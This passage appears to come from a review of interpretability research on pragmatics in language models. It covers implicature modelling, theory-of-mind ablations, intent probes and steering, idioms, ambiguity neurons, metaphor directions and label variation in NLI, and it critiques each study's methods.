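Suppose there are two equally likely states, "all passed" and "some but not all passed", and two utterances, "some" and "all". Let α be 1 and the utterance costs be zero. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each state a probability of 0.5, and one who hears "all" is certain that everyone passed. If not everyone passed, the speaker has to say "some", because "all" is false. If everyone passed, the literal listener gives the true state a probability of 1 after "all" and 0.5 after "some", so the speaker says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. "Some" is therefore three times as likely when not everyone passed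 as when everyone did, and the final listener who hears it gives "some but not all passed" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time, except that the fifth row also keeps the extra utterance from the fourth.

| Assumption | Probability of "not all" after "some" |
| --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.75 |
| Rationality of 4 | 0.94 |
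| 90% prior probability that all passed | 0.25 |
| The speaker could also say "some but not all" | 0.50 |
| "Some but not all" has a cost of ln 4 | 0.67 |
| Four students, with 1, 2, 3 or 4 passes equally likely | 0.94 |

In the fourth row the implicature disappears. A speaker who knows that some students failed now has a clearer way to say so, so choosing "some" is no longer evidence against "all". The modeler also chooses how to use the prior. In Degen's version, the literal listener uses it too, which lowers the third row's figure from 0.25 to 0.19.

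The model is therefore only a partial specification, because someone must supply the alternatives, the priors and the speaker's rationality before it can give a correct answer. That is hard to do for ordinary conversation. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer asks "Do you sell paste?" and the shopkeeper answers "I sell rubber cement", implying that the shop has no paste. To model this, a researcher has to decide what else the shopkeeper might have said.

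In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) say that researchers usually write such lists of alternatives by hand. Their study used language models to propose the alternatives instead, and found the proposals well suited to pragmatic modelling. The models were less reliable at evaluating alternatives by formal or theoretical measures. Generating alternatives with a model makes it easier to apply pragmatic theories to open-ended text, but the proposals aren't an independent standard for testing models.

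Some predictions don't need exact numbers. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) predicted that the implicature of "some" should weaken or vanish when the speaker has incomplete knowledge. They told 50 participants that letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and that three had arrived. Laura then said how many she had looked at and added, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks.

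The analysis kept only the responses in which participants had understood how much Laura knew. When she had looked at all three letters, they bet more on two checks than on three, so they had inferred "not all". When she had looked at only one or two letters, they didn't bet significantly more on two than on three.

The same design would work for testing a language model, because the "some" sentence stays the same while the implicature arises in some contexts and not in others. A probe might still detect only the number of letters Laura has seen. To check, a researcher could replace the "some" sentence with "The letters are on my desk". If the probe tracks the inference, its output should then no longer depend on that number.

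### Looking for units that pragmatics shares with theory of mind

The reasoning Grice described depends on what the speaker knows and wants. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) therefore investigated whether models use the same parts for pragmatics and for *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Brain-imaging studies suggest that the two overlap in humans.

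The first experiment tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 16 pragmatics datasets and 22 theory-of-mind datasets. The models' average scores in the two areas correlated at r = 0.68. Larger models tend to do better at both, but even after accounting for size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. Part of the link may come from the format, because many questions in both areas are about short stories.

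Tsvilodub and colleagues borrowed *functional localisation* from neuroscience to look inside the models. Neuroscientists find brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing activity during stories that require it with activity during similar stories that don't. Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted four sets of such stories, or *localiser suites*, and used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items in the same style.

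| Suite | Target items | Control items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs, and desires that don't match events | Outdated photographs or documents, descriptions of people and things, mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive and ironic remarks | Literal and meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | What a player in an economic game believes | How much money the player ends up with |
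| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly endangers another person | Someone accidentally harms themselves |

A *unit* here is one of the numbers in a layer's output. The researchers recorded each unit at the last token before the answer and compared its values on target and control items with a t-statistic. For unpaired items, this is

t = (mean on target items − mean on control items) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

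where s_T² and s_C² are the variances in the two groups and n_T and n_C the numbers of items. They selected the units with significant differences, up to 1% of all units in the model. A stricter *conjunctive* version required a difference between every kind of target item and every kind of control item. Combining the suites and versions in different ways gave eight localisers.

They then set the selected units to zero in 20 models and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units with the smallest differences. The table lists the six predictions and the average results over all models and localisers, with the range that has a 95% probability of containing each effect. The estimates are on a log-odds scale, where a drop of 0.30 would lower a score of 70% to about 63%.

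| Prediction | Estimate | Verdict in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Supported |
| It lowers them more than the control ablation does | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Supported |
| Ablation lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Supported |
| It lowers them more than the control ablation does | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Supported |
| Ablation does not lower general language scores | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Supported |
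| The effect on pragmatics is larger than on general language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | Not supported |

The failed prediction matters most for locating pragmatic inference, because disabling units that serve language in general would also lower pragmatics scores. The fifth prediction doesn't make up for it, since general language scores could have dropped by as much as 0.35. The study didn't show that general language was unharmed, only that the evidence of harm was inconclusive, which isn't surprising with two general language tests.

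Ablating the selected units lowered pragmatics scores by an average of 0.30. Ablating the control units, which barely distinguished target from control items, lowered them by 0.23, about three-quarters as much. Only the remaining 0.07 was beyond the effect of the control.

| Localiser | Drop in pragmatics | Drop beyond control ablation | Drop in general language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GameBeliefs | 0.58 | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
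| LatentBeliefs | 0.39 | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.36 | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
| All four suites | 0.29 | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.23 | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| MoralIntent | 0.16 | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.21 | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
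| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.16 | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |

Without GameBeliefs, the average drop beyond the control falls from 0.07 to about 0.01, because the positive results for LatentBeliefs and the negative results for other localisers cancel out. GameBeliefs was also the only localiser whose ablation clearly harmed general language.

The wording of the GameBeliefs items may explain this. In one published example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The model has to complete "Ben evidently believes that" in the target item and "Ben will now have" in the control item. Both items use the same story, which controls well for topic, but the researchers recorded the activations at the end of these phrases, where the first needs a clause and the second needs an amount of money. A unit that helps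 predict what kind of phrase comes next would be mistaken for a theory-of-mind unit, and removing it could easily harm the model's general language ability.

CommunicativeIntent should have been the most relevant suite, since it concerns irony and deception. Yet ablating the units selected using its conjunctive version harmed pragmatics less than the control ablation did, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. The items again suggest an explanation. Every item asks whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and the correct answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for target items and "literal" or "meaningless" for controls. Units that prepare the model to output those words would therefore show a large difference between target and control items. The selected units were concentrated in the last layers, where one would expect the model to prepare its next word.

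LatentBeliefs gives the best evidence for shared units, but those units may not be specific to mental states. In 13 of the models, the researchers also tested *entity tracking*, using questions about which box contains which object. For most suites, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, ablation harmed entity tracking more than it harmed pragmatics or theory of mind. Stories about false beliefs often involve someone moving an object while its owner is away, so a model has to keep track of objects to answer correctly. Ablation harmed performance on verbal and story analogies less, so it didn't damage all reasoning equally. The units may help a model track who has what and where, which would be useful for understanding hints but isn't pragmatic inference itself.

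### What the sender of a message wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving different messages the same ending. In each message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The recognition version begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." The criticism version begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both then continue "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

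A probe reads the activation just before the model replies. The last words are the same in both versions, so the probe can't rely on the identity of the token it reads. But the activation can still carry information from the opening, such as whether it contained the word "flaws". Kwon therefore wrote eight openings for each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs, and tested it on messages with the eighth, leaving out each pair in turn.

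In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48 on the same task, about chance. The best of ten probes with shuffled labels scored between 0.56 and 0.61 at these layers. Kwon obtained perfect scores on five other models, and 0.99 on two models not yet trained as assistants.

The bag-of-words control is weaker than it looks because it treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as unrelated, so it can't apply what it learns from one opening to another. A language model's starting vectors for those words are similar before any layer has processed them. A probe could therefore recognise a new opening by its critical vocabulary even if the model doesn't represent what the sender wants. A stricter baseline would average the starting vectors, as Singh and colleagues did in their study of introspection. The perfect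 score is also less impressive than a total of 120 messages suggests, because they contain only 16 different openings.

These openings also state what the sender wants, so they leave little to infer. In a second experiment, the sender gives only a reason for making the object. "It's a birthday present for my mom" should imply a wish for appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" a wish for scrutiny. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for the bag of words. This experiment is closer to what Grice studied. However, Kwon fixed the labels when writing the messages, and someone might well want criticism of a present before giving it. Asking readers what they thought the sender wanted would give a better reference standard.

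The probes might also detect warmth, since birthday presents are a warmer topic than portfolios. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 in Qwen-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-8B. Warmth therefore can't explain the whole result in Qwen-3B, but much of what the probe learned in Llama-8B didn't carry over to neutral messages. Another experiment compared people who wanted support with people who wanted practical help, again without the messages stating which. Probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for the bag of words.

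### Representing an intent and acting on it

Although the probe identified the stated intent perfectly, Qwen-3B offered unrequested feedback to about 35% of the people who wanted recognition. Qwen-7B did so about 40% of the time, Llama-8B about 43%, and the remaining three models 7% to 18%. Kwon concludes that models represent communicative intent more reliably than they act on it.

When senders asked for criticism, the three models with the larger gap offered feedback 68% to 80% of the time, about twice as often as when senders wanted recognition. Their replies depend on something in the opening, but that could be the words "be blunt" rather than an inference about the sender. Offering feedback to a sender who wants recognition doesn't prove that a model ignored the intent, because a helpful reader might congratulate someone and then suggest an improvement. Kwon acknowledges that withholding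 feedback isn't always the right response.

Kwon also steered the models towards recognition. At layer 30 of Qwen-3B, adding the direction that a probe uses to separate the two intents raised the share of recognition-seekers who received no unrequested feedback from 0.65 to 0.98. Similar steering raised it from 0.60 to 0.95 in Qwen-7B and from 0.57 to 0.85 in Llama-8B. An explicit instruction in the prompt did about as well in Qwen-3B (0.93). A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 0.45.

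In Kwon's experiment, the difference in mean activations between the two intents failed to steer the model at layer 24. This seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions close to the difference in means usually steer better than the best probe directions. But Kwon changed the layer and the type of direction together, so either change could explain the failure.

Some random directions affected replies almost as much as the learned one. Kwon steered replies to 24 messages towards criticism and then towards recognition, and counted how many more contained feedback when steered towards criticism. With the learned direction, the difference was 14 replies in Qwen-3B and 16 in Qwen-7B. The largest differences from 48 random directions of the same size were 13 and 15. For the contrast between support and help, random directions had effects as large as the learned one's in both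 models tested, which Kwon reports as a null result.

The learned direction might also just suppress feedback. When Kwon steered the models towards recognition on messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12 in the two Qwen models, and from 0.68 to 0.42 in Llama. We would see this drop whether steering made the model treat everyone as wanting recognition or simply suppressed feedback. Kwon replies that the direction is almost at right angles to another that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, but two different directions can still have the same effect on the output. A better test would look for behaviour that should change with the intent but doesn't involve feedback, such as how the model answers when asked what the sender was hoping for.

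Kwon also found that a probe can decode the intent at an earlier layer than the one where steering works. At layer 24 of Qwen-3B, the probe scored 1.00, but steering left the share at 0.67. At layer 28, steering raised it to 1.00. This fits the idea that the model identifies an intent first and uses it later. Kwon notes that the same order may be common for information that models do act on, but didn't run the comparison needed to check this.

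### Are rhetorical questions one thing?

Kwon's controlled messages don't show how well such probes would work on what people actually post online. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information in two datasets. RQ has 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the preceding tweet, and SRAQ has 971 from Reddit, each with its surrounding paragraph. Both use human labels as the reference standard.

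In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, probes reached an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on RQ and 0.8 to 0.85 on SRAQ. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other scored about 0.7 to 0.8. A researcher might conclude that probes trained on the two datasets detect the same representation of rhetorical questions.

Yao and colleagues argue against that conclusion. They ranked the questions in one dataset with a probe trained on it and with a probe from the other dataset, then compared the top 20% of each ranking. They measured agreement with the *Jaccard index*, the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in at least one:

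J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index was often below 0.2 for the most rhetorical questions and about 0.3 to 0.4 for the least rhetorical ones. The probes' directions also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues conclude that rhetorical questions don't lie along a single direction and differ more from one another than informational questions do.

The overlap figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because two probes can agree about every label and still have low overlap, with less at the rhetorical end. In SRAQ, 63% of the questions are rhetorical. If two probes separated the classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random, their top fifths would have a Jaccard index of about 0.19, and their bottom fifths about 0.37. This doesn't explain the same asymmetry in RQ, where rhetorical questions are a slight minority. Comparing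 probes trained on different halves of one dataset would show how much disagreement to expect from noise.

The examples give more direct support. One direction, calculated from SRAQ as a difference in means, ranked passages highest when they used rhetorical questions to build a long argument, such as one asking what human self-importance accomplishes. The direction from RQ favored short, local remarks. Its top-ranked passage was a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke, "you only drink to make other people more interesting?" Human annotators labeled the second-ranked passage a request for information, so the direction may respond partly to the form of a question.

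Length may be another cue. The top 1% of SRAQ passages averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the SRAQ direction and 126 when ranked by the RQ direction. Yao and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the SRAQ direction captures more of the wider argument. But the average passage has 58.5 tokens, so both directions ranked unusually long passages highest. Matching rhetorical and informational questions for length would show whether the probes still work without this cue.

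Yao and colleagues also steered Qwen3-32B while it wrote follow-up questions to 400 tweets. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical), and the average reached about 7 at several layers under strong steering, so the direction can influence what the model writes. But the rating instructions count a persuasive tone and implied answers as rhetorical, so a direction for argumentative style could produce the same scores. The paper doesn't compare the direction with random ones, and the experiment tests how the model writes questions, not whether it recognises that someone else's question needs no answer.

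## Does a model keep several readings of a phrase or question open?

"He kicked the bucket" can mean that someone died or that someone's foot hit a pail. A model has to choose between these readings, because its next words will usually fit one better than the other. It could encode both readings with or without also encoding that the sentence is ambiguous. It could also encode that "Who was the president in 1989?" doesn't specify a country, without encoding the answer for any particular country.

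A model's replies mostly show which reading it chose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that language models often give a single answer without acknowledging that the request had other interpretations. But they may still have detected the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answer directly when given only the question. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

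### Retrieving the figurative reading

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 245 idioms that people had rated as having a plausible literal meaning. The main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. The researchers gave it sentences to continue, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which might be followed by "sick" or "angry". They used a larger Llama model's behaviour as the reference standard for which words fit which reading. They gave that model two paraphrases, one with "die" and one with "kick the container", and took the 20 words that most favoured each. The figurative score F is the total probability of the 20 words for "die", and the literal score L is the total for the 20 words for "kick the container".

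Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Oh and colleagues ablated one attention or feed-forward step at a time by replacing its output at the idiom's tokens with the step's average output over all the idiom sentences. In layers 0 to 3, this lowered F and raised L. For example, ablating attention in layer 1 lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. Ablating steps in later layers had little effect.

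They then selected 20 attention heads whose ablation lowered F and raised L. They patched the output of these heads and of the early feed-forward steps from the idiom sentence into the one about kicking a container. On average F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29, while patching random components changed both by less than 0.01. But the standard deviations were 0.49 and 0.58. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so with spreads that large the patch must have lowered F for some idioms and raised L for some. The patch may also have carried the word "bucket" instead of the meaning "die", with the idiomatic meaning then computed in the rest of the model.

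Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B by comparing them with versions that replace one word with a near-synonym. The replacement, as in "He kicked the pail", destroys the idiom but barely changes the literal meaning. For the original idiom and each altered version, Gomes compared the activation at the last word with the activation at the end of a plain statement of the figurative meaning. By layer 4, the cosine similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6 for "That was a piece of cake" and less than about 0.45 for versions such as "a slice of cake".

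Gomes looked for the parts responsible by replacing the connections between parts of the model with their values from the altered sentence, and kept the connections whose replacement noticeably changed the similarity. Information moved between the idiom's words mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5, almost entirely at the last word. One attention head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms. For "kicked the bucket", replacing that head's contribution lowered the similarity by 0.20.

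This head might respond to idioms in general or only to particular pairs of words. It attends more to an earlier token when the product of the current token's *query* vector and the earlier token's *key* vector is higher. The query for "bucket" and the key for "kicked" gave 72, and "boat" and "missed" gave 70, but "boat" and "kicked" gave only 18. Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction and that there is no universal idiom direction. However, "buckets" and "pail" scored 66 on average with "kicked", almost as much as "bucket". The head's attention therefore hardly distinguishes the idiom from literal kicking, and other parts of the model must help to tell them apart.

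### Does the literal reading survive?

Gomes also concludes that the model keeps both the literal and figurative readings available until the context shows which one is meant. But the experiment measures only closeness to the figurative meaning, so it would give the same result even if the model had dropped the literal reading.

Oh and colleagues measured both readings. They traced two routes from the idiom to the predicted word, one through the next token, "because", and one that bypasses it. To test the first route, they replaced the activation at "because" with the one from a paraphrase. To test the second, they patched the idiom's own tokens and then restored the original activation at "because". The table gives the largest change at any layer.

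| Route | Patch from the figurative paraphrase | Patch from the literal paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through "because" | F +0.17, L −0.09 | F −0.10, L +0.13 |
| Direct | F +0.20, L −0.25 | F −0.10, L +0.10 |

They conclude that the direct route mainly carries the literal reading, while the route through "because" favours the figurative one. The evidence is better for the claim about the direct route, where putting in figurative content had about twice the effect of putting in literal content, as expected if the original content was mostly literal. At "because", the two patches had effects of similar size, which suggests that this route carries both readings about equally.

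Either way, the model keeps some of the idiom's literal meaning, though perhaps not a full literal reading. "Angry" is a likely continuation after "kick" whatever was kicked, so the separate words could raise L even if the model never combined them to represent someone kicking a pail.

### How context tips the balance

In another experiment, a sentence before the idiom pointed to one reading. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests kicking. Oh and colleagues kept only the cases in which the context shifted the predictions toward the reading it suggested, so the results describe how context works only in those cases.

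The model retrieved the figurative reading even in a literal context. Ablating the feed-forward step in layer 1 lowered F, the average total probability of the figurative words, by 0.33 in a literal context and by up to 0.62 in a figurative one. F must therefore have been at least 0.33 in the literal context before the ablation. But some of the figurative words, such as "old", may be likely after "because he was so" on any reading.

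Attention in layers 3 to 7 had the opposite effect. Ablating it in a literal context raised F and lowered L, so these layers normally help the literal reading. To test whether they were using the context, Oh and colleagues kept the idiom's queries but replaced the keys and values (a *value* is what a token passes on when another attends to it), so that the idiom's tokens drew information from the opposite context. The predictions moved towards the other reading, mostly when the replacement was in layers 2 to 6. When the original context was figurative, replacing them in layer 0 already had an effect. Context therefore seems to change the relative strength of the readings over several layers, without eliminating either one.

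### Neurons that signal an ambiguous question

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for a signal that an under-specified question has more than one reading. Neither idiom study looks for such a signal in phrases. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. In AmbigQA, annotators found questions with several plausible interpretations and wrote clarified versions. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" could become a question about the NBA game. In SituatedQA, the answer depends on a time or place, so "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes clear when "in Russia" is added. Zhang and colleagues label the original questions ambiguous and the expanded ones clear.

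They averaged each question's activations over all its tokens, usually at layer 14, and trained linear probes on 400 questions of each type. To find the neurons that mattered most, they ranked them by the size of the probe's weights, added noise to the top few, and chose the number of neurons at which accuracy fell most sharply.

| Model | Probe accuracy: AmbigQA, SituatedQA | Neurons selected | Abstention after steering those neurons | Abstention after steering all neurons |
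| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 93.3%, 94.1% | 1 | 18.0%, 23.8% | 68.8%, 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7%, 95.4% | 3 | 52.0%, 50.4% | 62.8%, 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.3%, 97.1% | 1 | 13.2%, 11.6% | 53.6%, 56.8% |

Probes that used only the selected neurons came close to these accuracies. In each model, the selected neurons were the same for both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues report that probes trained on one dataset generalised well to the other.

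They built a steering direction by contrasting clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had declined or queried. They used it to steer towards abstention on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly, so the abstention rate started at 0%. Steering the other way on questions where the model had abstained produced direct answers 17% to 56% of the time. Both rates started at 0%, so any disturbance could have raised them. But steering towards abstention left 93% to 99% of existing abstentions in place, which random disruption probably wouldn't have done.

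The direction of steering therefore matters, but it may control abstention rather than encode ambiguity, because the two groups of questions used to build it differ in both. Steering the model on clear questions would test this. If the model then declined to name the capital of France, the direction would control abstention in general. Zhang and colleagues checked that their probes classified 89% to 98% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but they didn't report steering on such questions.

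### Ambiguity or length?

Clarifying a question usually makes it longer, so a probe could do well on these datasets by measuring length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in a model's activations are enormous at a few tokens, often including the first, and stay nearly constant whatever the text. In Mistral 7B, these values occur at index 2070, which is also the index of the single ambiguity neuron that Zhang and colleagues identified in Mistral. This match makes the concern about length more specific.

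Averaging over a question's tokens would turn such a constant into a measure of length. If one token has the value M and the others are close to zero, the average over T tokens is

average ≈ M / T

With M = 1,000, a ten-token question gives 100 and a thirteen-token question gives 77. Real inputs may contain more than one of these values, but *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that a marker placed at the start of the text always carries them, in the same positions. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) replaced the values in Mistral 7B with their averages, and the model predicted text just as well. The values' exact size therefore seems to carry almost no information about the content.

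I suspect that Mistral's ambiguity neuron mostly measures length, although none of these papers tests this. That would explain why the neuron works on both datasets, since both clarify questions by adding words. It would also fit the trivia result if those questions tend to be long. The steering results don't rule out length, because Owen and colleagues found that setting these values to zero ruins Mistral's predictions, so changing them could alter its replies for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

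Question length alone may not explain the 93% accuracy, since some ambiguous questions are longer than some clear ones. Researchers would also need to check the selected neurons in Llama and Gemma separately. They could compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the number of tokens, or lengthen the ambiguous questions without clarifying them, as in "Could you please tell me who was the president in 1989?"

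### Sentences altered to mislead the model

Word-for-word substitutions avoid most of the problem with length. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, altered 40 ambiguous examples to build AmbAdv, a dataset of 1,529 sentences. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person may have the telescope. Changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps the sentence ambiguous. Changing it to "dress" leaves two possible grammatical structures, but only one is plausible, so the researchers label the sentence unambiguous. Other substitutions use a word that rhymes with the original, such as "gyroscope". Three annotators labelled half of the dataset, and their agreement was 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

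Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did badly when asked whether sentences were ambiguous. On sentences with ambiguous grammar, their average accuracy was 36% to 53%, where always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Gemma answered yes to almost every question. On sentences from AmbiEnt, a dataset that tests how ambiguity affects what follows from a sentence, the models scored between 30% and 70%.

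Probes did much better. On 142 variants of the telescope sentence, they reached about 90% accuracy at the last noun in Llama 3 and Gemma. At the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, their accuracy was about chance at layer 6 but around 90% in later layers. The models still answered badly even though the information was present at that position.

That information might not be about ambiguity, however. In many of these variants, the label depends on whether the last noun is something people look through. A probe that recognised optical instruments would do well even if the model did not represent who was holding the telescope. To rule this out, researchers could train the probe on the telescope sentences and test it on a different kind of sentence, such as "She fed her cat food".

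### Do the two results conflict?

Karamolegkou and colleagues found clusters of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences but no clear direction that codes for ambiguity. This need not contradict the finding that one neuron does so, because their conclusion comes from plots made with *principal component analysis*, which shows the directions in which activations vary most. If changing the noun moves the activations by 10 and ambiguity moves them by 1 in another direction, the plot will mostly show differences between nouns. A linear probe works by finding a direction, so its 90% accuracy means that some direction did separate those 142 sentences.

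The two papers also study different kinds of ambiguity. "Who was the president in 1989?" has an ordinary grammatical structure but doesn't name a country. The telescope sentence has two possible structures, and "kick the bucket" has an idiomatic meaning as well as a literal one. A model might detect that a country is missing without being able to count grammatical structures. Both results could therefore be correct for the examples each paper tested, but neither establishes a general signal for ambiguity.

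The telescope sentences could be used to test whether Zhang and colleagues' probes detect ambiguity in general or only measure length. Most variants are nearly the same length, so a probe that measures length should score close to chance, and one that detects ambiguity should score higher.

### Metaphor

Research on metaphor is about what kind of reading a sentence has, not whether a model keeps several readings open. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) labels every sentence as either literal or metaphorical, with no label for a sentence that can be read both ways. The labels for adjectives come from two existing datasets, with pairs such as "warm coffee" and "warm welcome". For the noun metaphors, ChatGPT shortened human-written examples to sentences like "The book is a puzzle", which the researchers then checked.

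Li and colleagues asked seven models to complete "This sentence is:" with "literal" or "metaphoric". Activation patching showed that activations at the full stop after the sentence strongly affected the answer, so they calculated the difference between the two classes' average activations at that position. The table shows how well this direction steered Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch.

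| Learned from | Tested on | Literal to metaphoric | Metaphoric to literal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives | Adjectives | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Nouns | Nouns | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Adjectives | Nouns | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Nouns | Adjectives | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The noun direction worked at least as well on adjectives as the adjective direction did, but the adjective direction lost much of its effect when applied to nouns. Directions from trained probes scored at most about 0.05, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for steering.

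Li and colleagues also trained a small *subspace*, a set of 16 or 32 directions, to flip the model's answer when patched. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace trained on adjectives pooled from eight domains, such as taste and temperature, did better in every domain than one trained on that domain alone. For depth adjectives, the pooled subspace flipped 91% of answers, while the depth-only one flipped 34%. The pooled subspace had more training data, but when the amounts were equal in Gemma 2 9B, it still did at least as well in six of the eight domains. They take this as evidence of a general concept of metaphor. But every domain used the same two answer words, so a subspace that prepares the model to output the word "metaphoric" would generalise just as well.

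Steering had a weaker effect in a test without those answer words, where the models had to explain what an adjective meant. For example, it changed Llama's explanation of "icy" pavement from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". At the strength that worked best on average, steering with the difference in means turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, depending on the model, and 3% to 28% of metaphorical ones into literal ones. The direction therefore affects more than the choice of label, at least when steering towards metaphor.

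These sentences are short and follow templates, and a direction learned from such examples may not carry over to ordinary text. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) learned a direction in GPT-2 Medium from 25 pairs such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They then tested it on 200 pairs from a corpus of real English, most of which used conventional metaphors. The direction put the metaphorical use on the correct side in only 107 pairs, which is not clearly better than chance.

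## What should a representation be compared with when people disagree?

The studies of metaphor and ambiguity gave each sentence one correct label, such as "literal" or "ambiguous". Researchers often get such labels by asking several people and keeping the most common answer, which hides how many people chose another. If two out of five readers interpret a sentence differently from the rest, a model that matches the minority's interpretation may not be wrong.

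The best evidence on this question comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), a task in which annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and choose *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, *contradiction* if it makes it definitely false, and *neutral* otherwise. For example, "A guitarist is playing in a band" entails "Some people are performing." In SNLI and MNLI, two widely used datasets, each test item has labels from five people, but researchers traditionally keep only the majority label. They therefore treat an item that all five people agreed on the same as one that split them three to two.

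### From five labels to a hundred

People who disagree about an NLI item sometimes cluster around different answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people judge each of nearly 500 items on a graded scale. If disagreement were just noise around one right answer, the ratings for an item should form a single bell curve. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) reports that a mixture of bell curves fitted the ratings better.

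Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites this work as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of the items. Plank proposed calling such differences *human label variation* rather than "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. The term excludes errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention.

For part of the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Because they were studying disagreement, they couldn't use it to identify careless workers. Instead, they mixed in easy items on which over 95% of another group had agreed, and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong.

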